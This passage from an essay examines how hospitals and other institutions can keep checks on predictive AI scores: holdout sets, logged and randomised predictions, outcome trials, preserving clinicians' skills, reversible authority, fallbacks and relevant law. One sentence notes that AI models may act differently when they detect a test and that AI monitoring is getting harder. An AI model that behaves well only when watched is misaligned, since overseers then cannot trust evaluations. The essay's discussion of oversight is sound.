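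The new techniques also handle "many" complications, not all of them. Suppose a surgeon has four complications a year that once required opening the abdomen, and new techniques take care of nine in ten. She now needs the old skill about once every two and a half years. With so little practice, she may put the remaining patient in more danger than before. Chehade's account also leaves open what happened to patients while the old skill was fading and the new techniques were not yet ready.

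Oettl and colleagues argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once a machine performs a task completely. Bainbridge's work on industrial plants suggests nearly the reverse, because partial automation takes away practice at a skill that people still need. Complete automation can make the skill unnecessary if something else can detect and handle failures. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the same Newsweek event that when AI is unavailable, "everybody is uncomfortable". A hospital where that is true still needs the old skills.

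### Four conditions

Before assuming that a system's authority is harmless, an institution can ask whether the prediction affects the outcome, whether it observes the outcome in every case, whether it has an independent check on the system, and whether it has a fallback. If the prediction does not affect the outcome and the institution observes every case, ordinary records remain good evidence of accuracy. When those records are incomplete or misleading, an independent check can expose errors, and a fallback lets the institution act on what it finds. Authority can sometimes help an institution observe more outcomes, as when an exploring algorithm selects applicants from unfamiliar backgrounds for interviews.

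| System | Does the outcome respond? | Is it observed for all cases? | Is there an independent check? | Is there a fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane track forecasts | No | Yes | Yes, the storm's actual path | Physics-based models and forecasters |
| Breast screening with AI | No, if the outcome is whether a cancer is present | No, slow-growing cancers can stay hidden | Partly, through interval cancers | Two radiologists, while enough of them keep the skill |
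| Computer-checked proofs | No | Yes | Yes, if people also check the statement | Hardly needed, since a finished proof stands without the AI |
| Go programs used for study | No | Yes | Yes, the results of games | Players who compete unaided |
| Binding loan score | Sometimes, if it also sets the interest rate | No, only for borrowers | Not for refused applicants | Loan officers, while they still assess cases |
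| ECMO cut-off | Yes | Survival is, but not how refused patients would have done on ECMO | No, once the rule is binding | Doctors who can still judge cases themselves |

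## What can keep the knowledge alive?

A hospital can set up an independent check on a score and pay for a fallback, although it cannot stop treatment from changing the outcomes it records. It should plan the check and the fallback before giving the score authority, because the untreated patients, clean records and practised doctors they require become scarcer afterwards.

### Leaving some patients out

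A holdout set is a random group of cases that an institution handles without the system. It avoids the problem with naive updating, which fits a new score to outcomes that the old score has already altered. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how to use one. Most patients get the current score. Doctors treat the rest according to ordinary good practice, and analysts fit the next score using only those patients. The new score then estimates patients' risk when no score is in use, as the original did.

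The hard part is choosing how many people to leave out. Held-out patients lose the benefit of the score, but a small group produces an inaccurate score for everyone else. If the hospital holds out n people from a population of N, then

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average harm per person without a score, such as complications, and k₂(n) is the average harm per person with a score fitted to n people. Extra data improve the score a lot at first and then less and less, so total harm is lowest at some intermediate group size. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a group that is slightly too large, because harm can rise much faster when the group is too small.

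They also prove a limit on the total harm done by imperfect scores and by holding people out, compared with giving everyone a perfect score. With a well-chosen holdout set, this harm grows no faster than N to the power 2/3, where N is the size of the population. At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large would bear about 100 times the harm, or a tenth as much per person. To achieve this, the hospital holds out ten times as many people for each update and updates ten times as often. If it never updates, or updates naively, the harm grows at least in proportion to N.

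The proof assumes that risks drift gradually, that the benefit of a score depends directly on its accuracy, and that doubling the data halves the squared error. If the formula is too simple to fit the real risks, adding data eventually stops helping, and the harm again grows in proportion to N. A sudden change, such as a pandemic, can make any score inaccurate until the next update.

Their worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors can use a score to decide which women should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, N is 400,000 and the best holdout set is about 10,000 women, or 2.6%. Another estimation method gives about 13,000, with almost the same number of cases, so the exact size matters little. The researchers did not have the original patient data and used synthetic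 data to estimate how quickly the score would improve.

By the paper's figures, about 8,800 women would develop pre-eclampsia over the five years if doctors had only the existing guidelines, and about 8,170 would if doctors used the score with a holdout set. There would be roughly 17 more cases among the held-out women than if their doctors had used the score. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the printed formula treats aspirin as preventing 63% of cases among the women who take it, while the trial it relies on found 37%.

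The ethical objection to a holdout set is that the hospital knowingly withholds a useful tool from some patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that every alternative gives the whole population a less accurate score, while a holdout set limits the harm to a few patients. They accept that a holdout set is impossible where no patient may go without a score, and consider it easier to justify for less serious conditions, such as tooth decay. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that the objection gets stronger once doctors regard the tool as part of standard care.

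The reply is convincing for pre-eclampsia, where the example implies fewer than two extra cases per 1,000 held-out women. For a rule that withholds treatment, being held out may even benefit the patient. The cut-off would deny ECMO to a patient with a 9% predicted chance of survival, but a doctor could still offer it if that patient were in the holdout set.

A holdout set can also fail if a doctor who uses the score on most of her patients learns to predict it for the others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning separate clinicians to the holdout set where that is ethical. Those clinicians would also maintain their skill at treating patients without the score. If the hospital waits until its doctors have lost that skill, the held-out patients will get worse care than patients did before the hospital adopted the score, and the next score will be fitted to the risks under that worse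 care.

### Logging and varying predictions

Hospitals could avoid withholding the score by recording every prediction and studying how outcomes depend on it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), show why the log is necessary. Suppose that a prediction shifts the outcome by b times its value, and that analysts fit a model perfectly to data collected under an old score. When the hospital replaces the old score with a new one, the model's mean squared error rises by

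b² × the average squared difference between the old and new predictions

If b is −0.4 and the new score is 20 percentage points higher for every patient, the model's predictions will be wrong by eight points. A model that takes both the facts about the patient and the recorded prediction as inputs could in principle anticipate this.

But a log is often not enough. A fixed formula always gives the same prediction for the same facts, so analysts cannot tell whether a group did well because of its characteristics or because of its score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that adding some randomness to the predictions can solve this problem. For example, suppose that doctors treat nobody without a score, and that the earlier patient, who has a 50% untreated risk, gets treatment whose intensity equals his score.

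| What the hospital does | Patients | Extra complications | Margin of error for the untreated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no score | 1,000 | 200 | 3 points |
| Gives 0.45 or 0.55 at random | 2,000 | None on average | 20 points |
| Gives 0.45 or 0.55 at random | 20,000 | None on average | 6 points |
| Gives 0.30 or 0.70 at random | 2,000 | None on average | 5 points |

Small variations are almost harmless but require many patients. Larger ones require fewer, but in the last row half of the patients have a 38% risk and the other half 22%, so the ethical objection applies again. The calculation also assumes that the response is linear down to a score of zero, while using a holdout set does not require that assumption.

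Hospitals with a cut-off may be able to learn something without randomising. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that researchers can also separate the effect of a prediction from that of the patient's condition when predictions come in a few distinct categories and the underlying risk varies smoothly. A hospital could compare patients just above and just below the 10% ECMO cut-off, who are nearly alike except in how the rule treats them. It would learn little about patients far from the cut-off. The approach also assumes that predictions change only the outcomes, and not which patients come to the hospital or what doctors record about them.

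### Estimating what treatment prevented

Ansari and colleagues propose monitoring a warning system without withholding or varying its output. They estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented, then add those back before judging the system.

Suppose a system flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Of those flagged, 30 have a complication, and so do 20 of the other 800, so 15% of the system's flags appear correct and it appears to catch 60% of complications. But doctors now treat 250 patients, up from 100, and treatment lowers each patient's risk by 40 percentage points. The 150 extra treatments therefore prevented about 60 complications among the flagged patients. Without those treatments, 90 of the 200 flagged patients would have had a complication. This means 45% of the flags were correct, and the system caught 90 of 110 complications, or 82%.

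The result depends heavily on the assumed benefit of treatment. If treatment lowers risk by only 20 points, the 45% becomes 30%, and if treatment does nothing, the original 15% was correct. As with the dialysis estimates, ordinary records can reveal the benefit only if nothing important is missing from them, and no test can confirm that. Ansari and colleagues' method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but they did not try it on a hospital's live results. It covers yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, and it assumes that the system influences doctors only through its alerts.

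The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction under those assumptions. In the example, it is 780 out of 800. A hospital can also estimate the benefit of treatment before it adopts the system, by comparing similar patients whom doctors treat differently. That comparison may no longer be possible once a binding rule takes effect.

### Trials that count deaths

A hospital can test whether using a model improves patients' outcomes instead of testing the model's accuracy. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of models in live use, whose results were mixed.

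| System | Type of study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, a sepsis model in San Diego | Before and after, 6,217 patients | Deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points |
| CONCERN, a warning system for hospital wards | Wards randomly assigned | Deaths fell by 35.6% |
| Early warning score at two Duke hospitals | Before and after, 85,322 patients | No effect on intensive care transfers or deaths |
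| Digital early warning system | Introduced to wards in stages | No effect on intensive care admissions or deaths |

COMPOSER compared 705 days before the model was introduced with 145 days after, so other improvements in sepsis care could explain some of the fall. The CONCERN trial's random assignment protects better against this, although Amusa and colleagues note that other efforts to improve care may have been under way during the trial.

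A trial of outcomes would detect the harm from the cancer model whose AUC rose as more patients died, but it cannot show why a system failed. At Duke, nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, so the null result is weak evidence about whether the score was accurate. A favourable result also reflects the doctors, patients and treatments at the time of the trial. Amusa and colleagues found that few papers described any continuing monitoring, which a hospital would need five years later.

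A general-purpose AI model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so good conduct in a test it can detect is weaker evidence of good conduct in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Keeping people in practice

Even a perfect record of a score's mistakes is of little use if nobody can take over. At the Newsweek event, Tanner reports, Eric Poon of Duke Health said part of his job was to work out which skills doctors need to keep.

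In aviation, pilots usually preserve a skill by practicing regularly without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable, but this recommendation is not evidence of a measured effect. In medicine, the evidence on unaided practice is mixed. Doctors in both the Japanese and the Polish colonoscopy studies kept doing some examinations without the software, but unaided detection declined in Poland and not in Japan. Unaided practice may therefore be necessary to preserve the skill, but the Polish result suggests that it isn't always sufficient.

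*Cognitive Debt* (2026) recommends mandatory audits of unaided performance and mandatory deliberate practice in high-stakes professions. It argues that people and firms adopt more AI than is best for society, and that the excess grows in good times, when nothing reveals the loss of skill. The recommendations follow from a theoretical model, and the paper offers no evidence that audits preserve skill.

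For an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations from before and another 800 from after. It could collect that many for a department, but hardly for one doctor. Testing doctors on recorded cases with known answers would be quicker. If the hospital included some cases that the system gets wrong, it could test both whether a doctor can work alone and whether she can catch the system's mistakes.

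Another option is to make doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's answer. The evidence for this is indirect. When the British breast-screening readers worked alone, they caught far more of the cancers the AI missed than they did when using it. A reader who judged first and never changed a correct answer could keep that entire advantage, but some readers would surely defer to the AI once they saw that it had flagged nothing. The experiment did not test this order of work or whether it preserves skill over several years.

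Judging first would also leave a record of what each doctor thought without the system, which would show how her skill was changing and where she and the system disagreed. But a hospital that required a full human reading of every scan would give up most of the time that AI saved in the Swedish screening trial. It could instead ask for first judgements on a random tenth of cases.

### Sending cases to whoever is more accurate

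Some systems decide case by case whether to answer or pass the case to a human, an approach researchers call learning to defer. Most assume that the human's accuracy is constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% later that morning. The paper's system uses the pattern of an expert's recent results to decide when to rely on her.

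In their test on chest X-rays, a simulated radiologist tired during each day and partly recovered after breaks. Accounting for this raised the average AUC of the human and AI together from 0.79 to 0.84 in one setting and from 0.77 to 0.81 in another. The researchers had exaggerated the swings in the radiologist's performance to make differences between methods show up. In a test that replayed real people's answers to an image-labelling task, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for three people, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

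These experiments are about fatigue, which rest can cure. The same policy could make deskilling worse. A doctor whose accuracy fell would get fewer cases, practise less and then get even fewer cases. The system would also have less information about her, because it can measure her accuracy only on the cases it sends her. Mou and colleagues recognise that a system that rarely defers to an expert cannot detect when she recovers, and suggest sending her occasional cases to check.

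When a doctor is losing skill, a hospital may need to send her more cases so that she gets practice, even though routing cases for the best accuracy today would send her fewer. A colleague or the system could check her answers afterwards, and her patients would bear little extra risk if that check was good.

### Making authority reversible

Under institutional capture, continuing to use a system takes no effort and dropping it takes a great deal. A hospital can change this by giving a score's authority an expiry date. After, say, three years, the score becomes optional advice unless the hospital renews its authority on fresh evidence. The case for this rests on reasoning rather than trials, and it depends on what counts as fresh evidence. The harmful cancer model would have passed a renewal based on its AUC measured during use. The hospital should therefore decide in advance to accept only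 evidence the score could not have influenced, such as results from a holdout set.

Authority can also change by degrees. In Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, an organisation combines an AI's recommendation with one from a separately validated process:

recommendation used = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

If the AI suggests putting 80% of a fund in shares, the reference process suggests 60%, and α, the weight given to the AI, is 0.25, the fund puts in 65%. The organisation adjusts α as evidence about the AI accumulates, giving more weight to the AI's validated record than to its reported confidence. In synthetic tests, this policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the reference process did better. The scores measure success against objectives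 that Dixon specified, and the only test on real data replayed past financial markets. Blending works only for quantities such as doses or investments, not for choices such as which patient receives a liver.

A deeper problem with adjusting authority to recent accuracy is that the system can affect the outcomes it predicts. The heart model's AUC fell because doctors gave preventive drugs to the right patients. A rule that rewarded accuracy would reduce the model's authority, heart attacks would increase, the AUC would recover, and the rule would restore the authority. The cancer model would gain authority as long as patients kept dying as it predicted. Recent performance is a safe guide only if the institution measures it on cases the system did not influence.

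All of these arrangements need a fallback. According to Amusa and colleagues' summary, alerts from one hospital's sepsis system rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the hospital temporarily switched the system off. It could do so with little preparation, presumably because its staff still knew how to recognise sepsis.

A fallback is easy to cut because it usually looks like waste. Suppose keeping one ready costs $1 million a year, and the main system fails about once in 20 years. The fallback is worth paying for if it prevents more than $20 million of harm each time the system fails. But a manager who cuts it will save money and see no harm in 19 years out of 20. This is a reason to commit the money when the system gains authority, before people get used to it working.

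### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can check a system when an institution no longer has the skill or incentive to do so, but only if they can examine it and report what they find. The people suing over nH Predict cannot obtain its data, rules or source code. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, have let METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that look for dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI systems, evaluate their models.

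A vendor's control over the evidence is one route to capture, and outside evaluations can weaken that control. How much they do so depends on what the evaluators can see and whether they need the vendor's permission to publish. It may also depend on who pays the evaluators and who can replace them, since credit rating agencies gave more generous ratings when issuers chose and paid them.

An evaluator with full access to a hospital's risk score could not tell from the model alone how treated patients would have fared without treatment. She would also need outcomes from the hospital, including some that the score had not influenced.

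### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to a legal duty to preserve human checks. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and it lists automation bias as a danger overseers must be aware of. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how an organisation should keep those people competent after ten years of relying on the system.

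If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, Article 15 of the Act requires its developer to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs. This requirement does not cover a fixed scoring system, even if its predictions cause the outcomes they predict. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the developer specified the change in the original assessment.

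As of late 2026, these duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act set their start for August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028. For uses such as credit scoring and hiring, the Commission proposed moving the start from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

The United States has no general federal equivalent, but it has rules for particular fields. Since 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had statutory power to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. A plan could provide for a holdout set, though the statute does not require one. Updating without a new application makes it easier to correct a score that has drifted, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that it could also let errors from naive updating go unnoticed.

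The 21st Century Cures Act (2016) exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can examine the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on them. The exemption makes sense only while those professionals still know enough to examine that basis. In Medicare Advantage, a physician or another suitable professional must review any denial of care made on medical grounds. That rule determines who signs the denial, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over nH Predict, which is about what determined the decision.

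### Making AI less accurate on purpose

The most drastic proposal is to limit the accuracy of AI advice so that people still have a reason to learn. In the knowledge-collapse model, accurate advice leads each person to put less effort into learning, and the shared knowledge produced by that effort declines. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest "deliberate garbling", or adding noise to an AI's recommendations. Where shared knowledge has already fallen too far to recover, this cap would come after a temporary suspension of such AI, which the MIT Stone Center describes.

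The cap has a drawback that the long-run results do not show. The table follows the community from the earlier numerical example, starting when AI advice with a precision of 10 arrives, with and without a cap at a precision of 2.

| Generation after the AI arrives | Correct decisions without a cap | Correct decisions with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 91% |
| Second | 96% | 90% |
| Third | 92% | 90% |
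| Fourth | 87% | 90% |
| Long run | 52% | 90% |

The first three generations do better without the cap, because they can combine accurate advice with knowledge they inherited. Under the cap, they would have to accept more mistakes, including medical ones, for the sake of people born later. A doctor would find it hard to defend giving a patient deliberately blurred advice, and if only one country imposed the cap, its citizens would look for uncapped advice elsewhere.

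*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls the remedy politically infeasible. It also objects that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. The model's most alarming result depends on the strength of that response. Without measuring it, a regulator could not tell where to set the cap, or whether a field needed one. A cap that was too strict would cause errors every year to prevent a collapse that might never have happened.

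The same paper favors better pooling of validated human knowledge, and Acemoglu and colleagues' results support this. In their model, wider sharing always raises welfare. If people in the example pooled what they learned with ten times as many others, the community without a cap would eventually make 82% of its decisions correctly instead of 52%. The cap achieves more, but pooling doesn't require any generation to accept worse advice. Hospitals could begin by publishing what they learn from holdout sets and from cases in which doctors and the system disagreed, whereas a cap would work only if every AI supplier obeyed it.
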